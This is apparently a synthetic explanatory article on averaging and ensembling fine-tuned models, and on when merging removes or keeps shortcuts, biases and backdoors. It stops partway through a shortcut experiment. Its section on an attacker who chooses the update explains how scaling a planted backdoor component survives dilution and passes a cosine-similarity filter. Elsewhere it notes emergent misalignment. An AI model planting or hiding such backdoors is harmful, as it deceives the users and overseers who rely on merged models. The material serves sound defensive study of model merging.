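# Averaging and ensembling fine-tuned models: when unwanted behaviour is removed and when it is kept

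## What it means to combine fine-tuned models

Model merging makes one neural network out of several by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine what a network does. The simplest version is weight averaging, in which each weight of the new network is the mean of the corresponding weights in the old ones. An output ensemble, the older technique, keeps all the networks and averages their predictions. Both methods usually combine models that were fine-tuned separately from the same starting model. The aim is usually to improve accuracy or to get several skills in one system.

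Fine-tuned models also pick up unwanted traits, such as a shortcut that happens to work on the training data, a social prejudice, or a hidden response to a secret trigger. Combining the models sometimes removes these traits and sometimes leaves them almost unchanged. The result depends a good deal on how many of the models have the trait and where they got it.

### Weights, deltas and adapters

A network is a function f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights, billions of them in a large language model. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are.

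Fine-tuning is the same process with a different start. Training begins from the weights of a model that has already been through a long and expensive first round of training, and continues on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. That starting model is the base model, with weights θ₀. (It need not be a raw pre-trained model. People often fine-tune a finished chat model, and then the chat model is the base.) If θᵢ stands for the weights of the i-th fine-tuned model, the change that fine-tuning made is

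δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

The delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it was trained from. Ilharco et al. (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named it the task vector. Deltas tend to be small. Yu et al. (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that fine-tuning a language model usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002. They could also delete 90% of a delta's entries at random, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability if they scaled up the remaining entries.

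A full delta takes up as much space as the model itself, so storing fifty of them takes fifty times the space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by freezing the base model and training a much smaller add-on. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns an update BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, applying a rank of 4 to two kinds of attention matrix reduced the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can compute W₀ + BA once, store the result, and run it as an ordinary model.

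A LoRA adapter is a low-rank delta, so whatever holds for averaging deltas also holds for averaging adapters, provided the products BA are averaged. Averaging the Bs and As separately generally gives a different result, because the product of the averages is not usually the average of the products.

### The two formulas

Take n models fine-tuned from one base, and give each a mixing weight αᵢ, its share in the result. The weighted average, in the form that Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, use to study unwanted traits, is

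θ_avg = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + αₙθₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

Plain averaging sets every αᵢ to 1/n. Because the shares sum to 1, substituting θᵢ = θ₀ + δᵢ gives

θ_avg = θ₀ + α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂ + … + αₙδₙ

The base comes through whole, and each delta shrinks to its share. (Hence the hope that averaging will cancel what only one model has.)

The output ensemble does its averaging after the networks have run:

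f_ens(x) = α₁f(x, θ₁) + α₂f(x, θ₂) + … + αₙf(x, θₙ)

The meaning of f varies slightly between papers. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average the raw scores that a classifier gives each possible answer, while Matena and Raffel, in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, average the final probabilities. Either way, ensembling and weight averaging require the same amount of training, but an ensemble of five models needs five models in memory and five runs for each input, while the averaged model needs one of each.

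Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models would give the same result as averaging their outputs if a network's output were a linear function of its weights. Because it is not, the weight-averaged model can behave in ways that could not be predicted by combining the original models' outputs.

Some merge rules can add deltas without shrinking them. Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, computes θ₀ + λ(δ₁ + … + δₙ) for a chosen scale λ. Setting λ = 1/n gives plain averaging, which shrinks each delta to 1/n of its size. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) uses λ = 1, which adds every delta at full strength, so there is no reason to expect dilution to remove anything.

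Three other rules come up often:

- Fisher merging, from Matena and Raffel, weights the average separately for each parameter by its Fisher information, an estimate of how much the model's output depends on that parameter.
- In TIES, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, drop the small entries of each delta, choose for every parameter the sign with the larger total movement, and average only the entries that agree with it.
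- DARE, from Yu and colleagues, zeroes a random fraction p of each delta and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) before some other rule does the merging.

### Why the average works at all

It is somewhat surprising that averaging models works. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that the main obstacle is the lack of a natural order among a layer's hidden units. If you reorder the units and rearrange their connections to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. A layer of n units therefore has n! equivalent arrangements, and two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly have different ones. Averaging their weights then mixes units that do different jobs.

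Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when it is possible to move between the weights of two trained networks without the error rising. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained both to the end on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two ends. If it is about zero (they allowed up to 2 percentage points), the two networks are linearly mode connected.

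When the copies split before any training, error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, even though both copies started from the same random weights. This rise in error disappeared when the copies split a little later, 3% of the way through training for a small network on small images and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

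Two fine-tunes of one base share all of the base's training, so they should be well past that point. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found no barrier between two image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, and clear barriers between models trained from random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together. On a task with ordinary photographs, the distance between them was 193, compared with 815 for the pair trained from random weights. On chest X-rays, the difference was much smaller (200 compared with 255).

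Closeness helps for a reason one can write down. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the plain average of two trained models:

loss(θ_avg) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. Halving the distance between the models reduces the bound to a quarter. The bound applies to average loss on a dataset, so a rare bad behaviour can appear or disappear without noticeably changing that average.

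*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still gives the same two conditions for a low-loss straight path, namely shared early training or a deliberate re-ordering of the units. Models fine-tuned from one base are usually connected, but not always. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers after fine-tuning with high learning rates, meaning large training steps. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports barriers between a model and its own fine-tuned version, both at high learning rates and when a planted cue in the training images predicted the label perfectly. Such a cue is an extreme case of a shortcut, so averaging may work badly for some of the models one would most like to clean up.

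### Model soups, and why people average now

Averaging several checkpoints from a single training run is an old technique, but the idea of averaging separate fine-tunes as a routine step dates to the 2022 model soups paper. At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a model many times with different settings, kept the best version and discarded the rest. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, 72 times on ImageNet, then combined the models in two ways instead of choosing one. For a uniform soup, they averaged all 72. For a greedy soup, they added models one at a time from best to worst and kept each only if accuracy on held-out data did not drop, which left 5 models. They tested the results on ImageNet and on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches.

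| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on unusual images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Output ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup is slightly less accurate than the best single model on ordinary test images but more than three points more accurate on unusual ones. With a larger vision model, a greedy soup of 14 of 58 fine-tuned models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The greedy filter selects models by their accuracy on ordinary held-out data, so it will include a model with a bad habit if the habit doesn't lower that accuracy.

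Developers still average models to improve accuracy and robustness. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, takes the plain mean of three runs trained from one checkpoint. The mean scored higher than each run on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) also uses averaging to improve robustness and generalization without extra training, but it averages six late checkpoints of one run rather than separate fine-tunes.

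The other reason to combine models is to join their skills using little compute. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of deltas from image tasks and kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. Their best model combining all eight tasks kept 91.2%. *Souper-Model* (2025) picks a specialist for each category of a benchmark, averages them, and reports more consistent performance across the categories. Merging off-the-shelf models may help little, though. Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models, and only task arithmetic reliably helped, generally by less than 1% averaged over all the benchmarks.

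### Five fine-tunes, one bad habit

Say a clinic downloads five fine-tunes of the same open model, all made to answer patients' questions. Four of them are fine. The fifth tells anyone who has missed a dose to take double the next time. The clinic has no idea, and averages all five. (Matena and Raffel did the harmless version of this, averaging five public checkpoints of the language model BERT that strangers had fine-tuned with settings of their own.)

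The carrier, the model with the bad habit, has a mixing weight of one fifth, so the average contains one fifth of its delta. The formula alone doesn't determine whether the averaged model still gives the advice. The habit might need nearly the whole delta to show up at all, or a fifth might be enough. An output ensemble keeps the carrier intact, so the other four models' outputs have to outweigh the carrier's every time the question comes up.

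If all five models give the bad advice, each delta may have shrunk, but they all point in the same direction, so averaging cancels much less. So the first thing to know about a trait is whether the models share it, and the best clue is where it came from.

An unwanted behaviour may come from the base model, in which case every fine-tuned model inherits it unless that model's own training removed it. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one base make very similar mistakes, more so than two models trained from scratch, as we would expect if many of their faults came from the base.

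Unwanted behaviour may come from training data or a reward that several models shared. Five teams can fine-tune independently and still use the same popular dataset or the same reward model (a model that scores answers, which another model learns to score higher on). An error in either then appears in all five fine-tuned models, even though the base model never had it.

It may come from one model's own data, as with the clinic's fifth download. This is the favourable case for averaging.

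Somebody may instead have planted the unwanted behaviour on purpose. The standard example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the simplest case one model out of five has the backdoor, which looks like the favourable case. But an attacker who expects a merge can prepare for it, for instance by making the planted change large enough to survive dilution, so the number of models with the backdoor doesn't reliably predict whether merging will remove it.

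Models can also share an unwanted behaviour that they learned from different data, even without an attacker. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies two adapters, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The training sets have nothing in common, and each narrow habit appears in only one model. Yet both models give harmful answers to general questions unrelated to either topic, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

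### Measuring a trait before and after

Testing whether a trait survived requires a probe, which is a set of inputs on which the trait shows. Zaman and colleagues planted shortcuts in text classifiers, such as a special token that always appeared with one label, and used two test sets. In the first, the shortcut determines the correct label, so accuracy measures how far the model has learned the shortcut. The second tests the ordinary task. Both are necessary because a merge that wrecks the network removes the shortcut along with everything else the model learned.

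The researcher runs the same probe on the carrier and on the combined model, and compares. Zhou and Rodolà report the result as retention, corrected for the floor, which is what the base model scores with no fine-tuning:

retention = (combined model's score − floor) / (carrier's score − floor)

Suppose a shortcut test has two possible answers, so that a base model guessing at random scores 50%. If the carrier scores 90% and the merged model 60%, the merged model has kept 10 of the carrier's 40 points above chance, or 25% of the shortcut. Dividing 60 by 90 without subtracting the base model's score would put retention at two thirds. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's tests, skipping this correction would have inflated retention by about nine points. When both parents have the trait, Zhou and Rodolà compare the merged model's score with a weighted mean of the parents' scores.

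Retention means little without the carrier's mixing weight, and papers write that weight differently. Frankle and colleagues use α for the share of the first model, while Song and Zheng use it for the share of the second. Zhou and Rodolà use λ for the share of the diluting adapter, so a high λ means very little of the carrier. They also rescale the diluting adapter to match the size of the carrier's delta. Without that step, the larger delta would contribute more to the merge even at equal weights.

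Testing whether a trait was removed also requires inputs that bring it out. If a backdoor needs a trigger that the test inputs lack, both the original backdoored model and the combined model will seem clean, even if the combined model still has the backdoor.

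## Theory: why averaging should cancel what one model has and keep what all share

The clinic's averaged model may still tell patients to double their dose. That depends on how a fifth of the bad download's delta changes the output, and on whether the other four models change it in the same direction.

### What shrinks and what stays

Suppose each delta has a part c that all n models share and a part uᵢ that only model i has, so that δᵢ = c + uᵢ. The plain average is then

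θ_avg = θ₀ + c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Averaging n models keeps the base weights and the shared part c at full size, and shrinks each model's own part to 1/n. If only the fifth download learned the dosing advice, the advice is in u₅, and the clinic's averaged model keeps a fifth of it. If all five teams trained on the same faulty dataset, the advice is in c, and averaging fifty such models would leave it at full strength. Averaging also keeps any behaviour the base model already had.

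Averaging shrinks the unshared parts but doesn't remove them entirely, because every model contributes one. If they all have length s and point in unrelated directions, their mean has length s/√n, or about 0.45s for five models. The shared part, whether a skill or a fault, is therefore larger relative to the unshared part in the average than in any single model.

### From weights to outputs

All of this concerns weights, and what people care about is behaviour. For models that lie close together, the step from one to the other is short. A small move in the weights changes the output by roughly the gradient g (how strongly the output responds to each weight) times the move:

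f(x, θᵢ) ≈ f(x, θ_avg) + g·(θᵢ − θ_avg)

Averaging both sides over the n models removes the gradient term, because θ_avg is the mean of the θᵢ and so the differences θᵢ − θ_avg sum to zero. The mean of the models' outputs is therefore approximately the output of the averaged model.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the error in this approximation grows with the square of the largest distance between any one model and the average. They also compared the averaged model with the output ensemble on pictures of everyday objects in an artistic style that the models had not seen in training. The averaged model's accuracy stayed close to the ensemble's and was usually slightly higher.

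The approximation gets worse as the models move apart. In their model soups experiments, Wortsman and colleagues found that soups and ensembles had similar accuracy at small learning rates, but ensembles did better at high ones. They derived a formula for the difference in loss between the two. Upward curvature of the loss along the line between the models favours the soup, and disagreement between the models' scores favours the ensemble, though the second effect is small when the soup's predictions are confident. They did not expect the formula to be accurate at their highest learning rate, which left the models far from the base.

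Weight averaging also differs from output ensembling because layers multiply. Suppose a trait's strength is the product of a change a in one layer and a change b in the next, and only one of n models has these changes. An output ensemble gives the trait a strength of ab/n. Weight averaging shrinks each change before they are multiplied, so the strength is (a/n)(b/n) = ab/n². With five models, weight averaging leaves a twenty-fifth of the trait's original strength, while an output ensemble leaves a fifth. If all five models have both changes, both methods keep the full strength ab.

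Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, analyse this product term for a two-layer network. In their simplified model of two classifiers, a feature that both use counts twice as much as a feature that only one uses in the ensemble, and four times as much in the weight average. They suggest this explains why weight averages often beat ensembles on unusual images. In one simulation, each model had 5 reliable features and 20 unreliable ones, and the two models shared 4 of the reliable features but only 1 of the unreliable ones. Each model alone scored about 94%, the ensemble scored 98.9% and the weight average scored 99.9%. The extra emphasis on shared features helps here because most of them are reliable, but it would presumably hurt if they were shortcuts.

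### Why behaviour need not fade in proportion

Even where the approximation is good, a fifth of the delta need not produce a fifth of the behaviour. Suppose a model shows the behaviour whenever some internal score is above 0. The base model scores −2, so it never shows the behaviour. A carrier's delta adds 6 to the score, and a clean model's delta adds nothing.

| Models in the average | Carriers' total share | Score | Fires? |
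|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier alone | 1 | +4 | Yes |
| Carrier and one clean model | 1/2 | +1 | Yes |
| Carrier and two clean models | 1/3 | 0 | No |
| Carrier and three clean models | 1/4 | −0.5 | No |
| Two carriers and two clean models | 1/2 | +1 | Yes |

With k carriers among n models, the score is −2 + 6k/n, and the behaviour fires when k/n is more than one third. Averaging a single carrier with one clean model therefore makes no visible difference, but averaging it with two removes the behaviour completely. A researcher who tested only pairs would conclude that averaging doesn't work on this trait, and one who tested only groups of four would conclude that it works perfectly.

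How strongly the carrier was trained matters as much as the number of models. If it is trained harder, so that its delta adds 18, the behaviour survives whenever the carrier's share of the average is above one ninth, as it is in an average of eight models. If it is weakly trained and its delta adds only 3, averaging it with a single clean model removes the behaviour. All of these carriers show the behaviour every time when tested alone, so the usual test doesn't measure how much dilution the behaviour can survive.

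When every model is a carrier, k/n is 1 and the score stays at +4 for any n, so collecting more models from the same source doesn't help.

Many traits have no sharp cutoff, so suppose instead that the score sets the probability of the behaviour through the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The base then shows the behaviour 12% of the time, the carrier 98%, the half-and-half average 73%, and the average with a quarter share of the carrier 38%. Measured from the base's 12%, half the delta keeps 71% of the trait and a quarter keeps 30%. Retention should exceed the mixing weight when the carrier was trained well past the point where the behaviour became reliable, because the first part of the dilution lowers the score without making the behaviour much less frequent.

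Merging rules that add deltas at full strength can produce behaviour that neither parent showed. If the base model scores −2 and two fine-tuned models have deltas that each add 1.5, both models score −0.5 and seem clean. Plain averaging also gives −0.5, but task arithmetic with a scale of 1 gives −2 + 3 = +1, which is high enough for the behaviour to appear.

### Errors that the models have in common

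Some faults are better described as errors of varying size, such as an estimate that comes out too high or too low. Suppose each of n models makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean error:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For σ = 1 and five models, this is 0.20 if the errors are independent. If ρ = 0.6 it is 0.68. Going from five models to twenty only brings it down to 0.62, and no number of models will bring it below 0.6. (Theorems about ensembles of reward models run into the same kind of floor.)

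Averaging does not reduce bias, an error that all models make by the same amount, at all. If every model overestimates by b, so does their mean, regardless of the number of models n.

Ramé and colleagues extended this reasoning to weight averaging. For squared error on some test distribution, the expected error of an average of n models is

bias² + variance/n + ((n − 1)/n)·covariance + locality

Setting the covariance to ρσ² turns the two middle terms into the formula above. The locality term is the error added by averaging weights rather than outputs, and grows with the squared distance between the models and their average.

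Bias here has an exact meaning. It is the gap between the right answer and the average prediction of all the models that the training procedure could have produced. A fault that comes from the shared base or shared data appears in nearly all of those models, so it belongs to the bias. A fault that comes from the luck of one run, such as the order of the examples, belongs to the variance and gets averaged away. (The derivation assumes that all the models come from the same distribution of training procedures. One odd download trained on different data, like the clinic's, doesn't quite fit.)

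On DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections where the main difficulty is that the test images are of a kind not seen in training, the best of 20 fine-tuned models averaged 64.6% accuracy. Averaging the weights of all 20 models produced a single model that reached 66.8%.

ColoredMNIST is the opposite case. It consists of handwritten digits in colours that predict the label in training. In the hardest test, this link is reversed, so a model that relies only on colour would be right about 10% of the time. A single model scored 10.3%, an average of 20 models scored 10.6%, an average of 60 scored 10.3%, and an output ensemble of 20 scored 9.9%. When the researchers used data from the test distribution to choose among trained models, a single model reached 21.5%, but the plain average of 20 still scored 10.6%. Under the same conditions, two methods that train a model to ignore cues whose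 meaning varies between datasets reached about 59%, which is good evidence that the problem is solvable but that averaging doesn't solve it.

The covariance term is the one a developer can reduce, by making the models differ. Ramé and colleagues measured how often two models erred on different images rather than the same ones. The more the models differed in this way, the more the average gained over the mean accuracy of its members, and this effect grew with the number of models. Models from separate runs differed more than snapshots from one run, and their average was better. But the average could be worse than its members when the researchers used extreme training settings or gave the models' final layers different random starts. The models' weights then differed too much for the locality term to stay small.

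### Different shortcuts can outvote each other

Lin and colleagues give an example of why differences between models help. A classifier must tell dogs, cows and camels apart. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns to use shape and fur. For a brown dog on grass, the first model gives scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel. The second gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but their mean scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combination correctly picks dog.

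They found that this happens in practice. When they averaged CLIP's weights with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, the averaged model correctly classified many images that both original models got wrong, particularly when the images were unusual. In every collection, the averaged model was wrong and both original models were right on about 0.5% of images.

However, the combination picks whichever answer the models jointly rate highest, whether or not it is correct. That can be an answer every model ranked second. If the animal in the example had been a cow, the first model would have been right and the combination wrong. So a harmful answer that several models rank a close second could in principle come first after averaging.

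The mechanism also leaves every shortcut in place. The combined model uses more of them than either parent did, but each has less influence. Lin and colleagues simulated two classifiers, each with 2 reliable and 3 unreliable features, and no features in common. One classifier gives a clearly wrong answer only if all 3 of its unreliable features point to the same wrong class. The pair does so only if at least 5 of the 6 point to the same wrong class, which is much less likely. With a 90% chance that each unreliable feature took a random value at test time, each model alone scored 86.6% and their average scored 97.4%. When the models shared one reliable and one unreliable feature, the average's score fell to 94.3%.

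They then trained small networks on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches. In one dataset, each patch had its own colour code for the label, which gave the networks 32 separate shortcuts. In the other, all the patches were the same, so there was only one shortcut. At test time, each colour cue had a 70% chance of being replaced by a random colour.

| Models in the output ensemble | Accuracy with 32 shortcuts (%) | Accuracy with one shared shortcut (%) |
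|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7 | 37.4 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 84.4 | 37.4 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 37.4 |

A model that used only colour in the second dataset would be right 37% of the time, because the colour cue is kept in 30% of images and a random colour is correct in a tenth of the rest. So all the networks had learned the same colour shortcut, and an ensemble of sixteen did no better than a single network. The experiment clearly demonstrates the difference between shared and unshared traits, but it combined the outputs of networks with different random starts. Lin and colleagues didn't test weight averaging on this data because that method needs models with a common base.

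Making models differ is also not enough, because models with different bad habits and no good ones share no useful behaviour for averaging to keep. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examines methods that train a set of models to rely on different features. It concludes that this diversity doesn't efficiently produce good behaviour on new kinds of data unless something else, such as the choice of architecture or pre-training, inclines the models towards the right features.

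Another condition is that no model is much more confident than the others. In Lin and colleagues' theory, scaling up one of the two models by a factor of more than √5 in each layer lowers the weight average's accuracy by at least 3.4 percentage points when 90% of the unreliable features take random values. Fine-tuned CLIP was overconfident on one collection of difficult photographs, where it was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence above 70%. Training it in ways that limit overconfidence, then averaging it with the original CLIP, raised mean accuracy on unusual images from 63.0% to 64.9%. Dividing the fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging helped nearly as much. An overconfident carrier would have more influence than its mixing weight alone would give it, much like the carrier whose delta added 18.

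### Models that do the same task by different means

So far the models have used different features while their weights stayed close enough for averaging to work, but these two conditions can conflict. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. If randomizing the background of a picture affects one model but not the other, the two are mechanistically different, even if they are equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

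The researchers created such a pair by training one network on images that each contained a small box whose position revealed the label, and another on images without boxes. They found a curved path of low loss between the two sets of weights. Loss did not stay low along the straight line between them, whose midpoint is the plain average, even after they reordered the hidden units to match.

This led to the conjecture that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, they must use different mechanisms, which they prove for a simple network and support with experiments on larger ones. The converse is less certain. Song and Zheng summarize the work as showing that models which rely on fundamentally different features cannot be joined by a simple path, but the original paper explicitly allows exceptions, particularly when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. A successful average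 therefore doesn't prove that the models share mechanisms.

Text models show the same pattern. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) finds that classifiers fine-tuned on three language tasks fall into clusters. Loss stays low on the straight line between two models in the same cluster, but there are barriers between clusters. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster largely ignored word order, while models in another used rules of thumb about syntax. These differences hardly showed on ordinary test data. Averaging may therefore fail to cancel a bad heuristic, because models that average well together are likely to share it, and models that lack it may be in another cluster, where averaging damages the network.

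A second reason to expect shared faults is that fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove a shortcut that the base model has learned. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* took a base model trained on images of which 60% had the box, and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean images. It then classified clean images with about 76% accuracy. To test whether the model still used the box, the paper swapped the picture underneath and left the box in place. The model gave the box's label 83% of the time after fine-tuning with a medium learning rate and 90% with a small one, when guessing would give 10%. If five teams fine-tuned that base model on five clean datasets at similar learning rates, all five models would probably still use the box, and so would their average.

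### When agreement between updates helps

Removing traits by averaging requires models that differ, but accuracy seems to benefit from merging similar ones. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, merged 70 of the CLIP models from the model soups work in every possible pair, 2,415 in all. They compared the accuracy of each merged model with that of its better parent on ImageNet and on unusual images. Many merges were worse on both. The ones that improved on both came from pairs whose deltas pointed in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

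The merging rule, Model Stock, may account for some of this. It averages the two deltas in each layer and multiplies the result by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity between them. At c = 0.5 the layer keeps two thirds of the averaged delta, and at c = 0.1 only 18%. A poorly aligned pair therefore produces a model close to the base model, which will do worse on ImageNet than a good fine-tune. The layer-by-layer comparison of similarity also covers only one successful pair and one unsuccessful pair.

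A second experiment is more convincing because it used ordinary soups. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues started with the best model and added others only if their deltas were similar enough to those already in the soup. They didn't check accuracy when adding models, yet the result was about as good as a greedy soup chosen by held-out accuracy. Similarity may partly be a sign of moderate training settings, since the models trained with high learning rates are the ones that average badly.

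The result also conflicts less with Ramé and colleagues' findings than it appears to. They measured the gain over the members' mean accuracy, and an averaged model can easily exceed that mean and still be less accurate than the better member. They also measured diversity in predictions, whereas cosine similarity compares weights. Two models whose weights moved in broadly the same direction can still make mistakes on different images.

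*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) treats models trained on different tasks as a separate case. For these models, low similarity is normal and often desirable. *DivMerge* (2025) reports that deltas for different tasks usually have a cosine similarity near zero, and takes this as a sign that they will interfere less. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the merged model collapsed when the similarity between tasks was artificially raised and each model's own performance was held fixed.

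Cosine similarity may be the wrong measure. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found no significant correlation between it and the loss from merging (p-values between 0.26 and 0.64 across methods). The similarity of the models' hidden states (their internal activity on the same inputs) predicted this loss better.

There is still a real tension for anyone who wants to remove a trait from models of the same task, and the geometry makes it plain. If n deltas all have length s, and each pair has cosine similarity c, the squared length of their average is

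s²(c + (1 − c)/n)

This is the same formula as for correlated errors, with similarity in place of correlation. People choose models with similar deltas because this raises c, so the average keeps more of what the models learned. But such models often come from the same data and the same recipe, so they have the same faults, and the average keeps those too.

A similarity filter also won't reliably exclude the only model that carries an unwanted behaviour. If that model's delta equals a clean model's delta plus an orthogonal backdoor component one tenth as long, the cosine similarity between the two deltas is 0.995, so the filter would accept the model.

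### A contributor who can choose the update

Dilution depends on the carrier's delta being about the same size as everyone else's. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), an older paper on distributed learning, shows what can happen when someone is free to choose that size. In its setting, a central server trains a model by combining updates proposed by many computers, some of which may be faulty or hostile and send anything at all (Byzantine behaviour). The paper proves that if the server uses any fixed linear combination with non-zero shares, one such computer can make the result equal any value.

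The proof takes one line. Suppose the server averages V₁ to Vₙ with shares α₁ to αₙ, and the attacker controls Vₙ and wants the result to be U. The attacker sends

Vₙ = (U − α₁V₁ − … − αₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/αₙ

The others' contributions cancel and U is left. Lowering the attacker's share only makes the required update larger.

For merged models, the V's are deltas. Suppose four honest teams change one weight by 0.001, 0.002, −0.001 and 0.002, and an attacker wants the average of all five changes to be 0.003. The honest changes sum to 0.004, so the attacker submits 5 × 0.003 − 0.004 = 0.011. If the attacker does this for every weight, the merged model is exactly the one the attacker chose.

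The theorem assumes a powerful attacker, who can send an update of any size, knows the combining rule and has seen everybody else's update. It also assumes that the server can't tell who is hostile, since otherwise it could set the attacker's share to zero. But somebody uploading a model to a public site usually doesn't know what others will merge it with. A change of 0.011 would also look odd next to the 0.002 that Yu and colleagues found to be typical of fine-tuning, and a model changed that much might work so badly on its own that nobody would download it.

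An attacker who only wants to add a backdoor, however, just has to make the planted component about n times larger, so that it returns to full strength after averaging. The honest deltas don't have to be cancelled. If the backdoor needs only a third of its full strength to fire, as in the threshold example, a factor of two would be enough in a merge of five.

The theorem covers only linear combinations. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a non-linear rule called Krum, which picks the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. They proved that it tolerates f hostile contributors out of n when 2f + 2 < n, provided the honest updates are independent and don't vary too much. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) extends the guarantee to any hostile minority, using a slightly adapted version of Krum.

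## Experiments with planted shortcuts, social biases and memorised text

The ethics statement of *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging networks trained from different random starts, raised the questions of whether merged models inherit their parents' biases and whether merging makes them lose rare examples. Zaman and colleagues ran the first direct test of both questions in 2023.

They had two hypotheses. Averaging preserves knowledge that the models share, and it tends to erase knowledge that is unshared and independent. If s(θ) is a model's score on the probe for one such piece of knowledge, they expect

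min s(θᵢ) ≤ s(θ_avg) ≤ max s(θᵢ)

so the merged model should score no lower than its lowest parent and no higher than its highest. When all the parents score about the same, this leaves the merged model little room. When one parent has a shortcut and the other lacks it, the allowed range runs from no shortcut to the whole of it, so the inequality fits full retention as well as complete loss. It is also a conjecture, and several of their own results break it.

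### Shortcuts in a sentiment classifier

The first experiment used BERT-base, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights, and SST-2, a collection of short movie-review snippets labelled positive or negative. Zaman and colleagues invented two tokens, 0 and 1, that never occur in ordinary text. They inserted these tokens into a small part of the training data, about a fifth the size of the rest, and set the labels there by a rule that ignored what the review said. For example, one snippet that called a film gorgeous got a negative label because it contained token 0. The larger part kept its true labels, but they also inserted a token at random into a quarter of its examples so that the altered part wouldn't stand out.

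| Rule | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Single token | Which token is present |
| Token in context | Which token is present alongside a third, "context" token |
| Ordered pair | Which token comes first |
| Last token | Which token comes last |
| OR | Negative only if both inserted tokens are 0 |
| AND | Positive only if both inserted tokens are 1 |
| More than | Which token occurs more often |

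They trained a separate model on each rule until it scored above 95% on a test where only the rule gave the right answer and guessing would score 50%. Then they moved along the straight line from one model's weights to another's, measuring shortcut accuracy and ordinary sentiment accuracy at each step.

A control experiment used random weights at the far end of the line, scaled to be about as far from the base as a typical fine-tuned model. Shortcut and sentiment accuracy both fell to chance, because averaging removes behaviour the other model lacks, including wanted behaviour.

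Interpolating between the weights of the ordered-pair model and the token-in-context model preserved sentiment accuracy at every mixing ratio, and neither shortcut remained at the midpoint. Each model had learned its own shortcut almost perfectly, but half of its weight change from fine-tuning was not enough to keep it. Averages of three models showed the same pattern, with the shortcuts weakest when the three models contributed about equally.

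In the most informative test, two models both learned the "token in context" shortcut, while one also learned "ordered pair" and the other "OR". The merged model kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two. All three shortcuts were artificial rules about the same kind of token, in the same pair of networks, so the obvious explanation for the difference is that the models shared only one of the rules.

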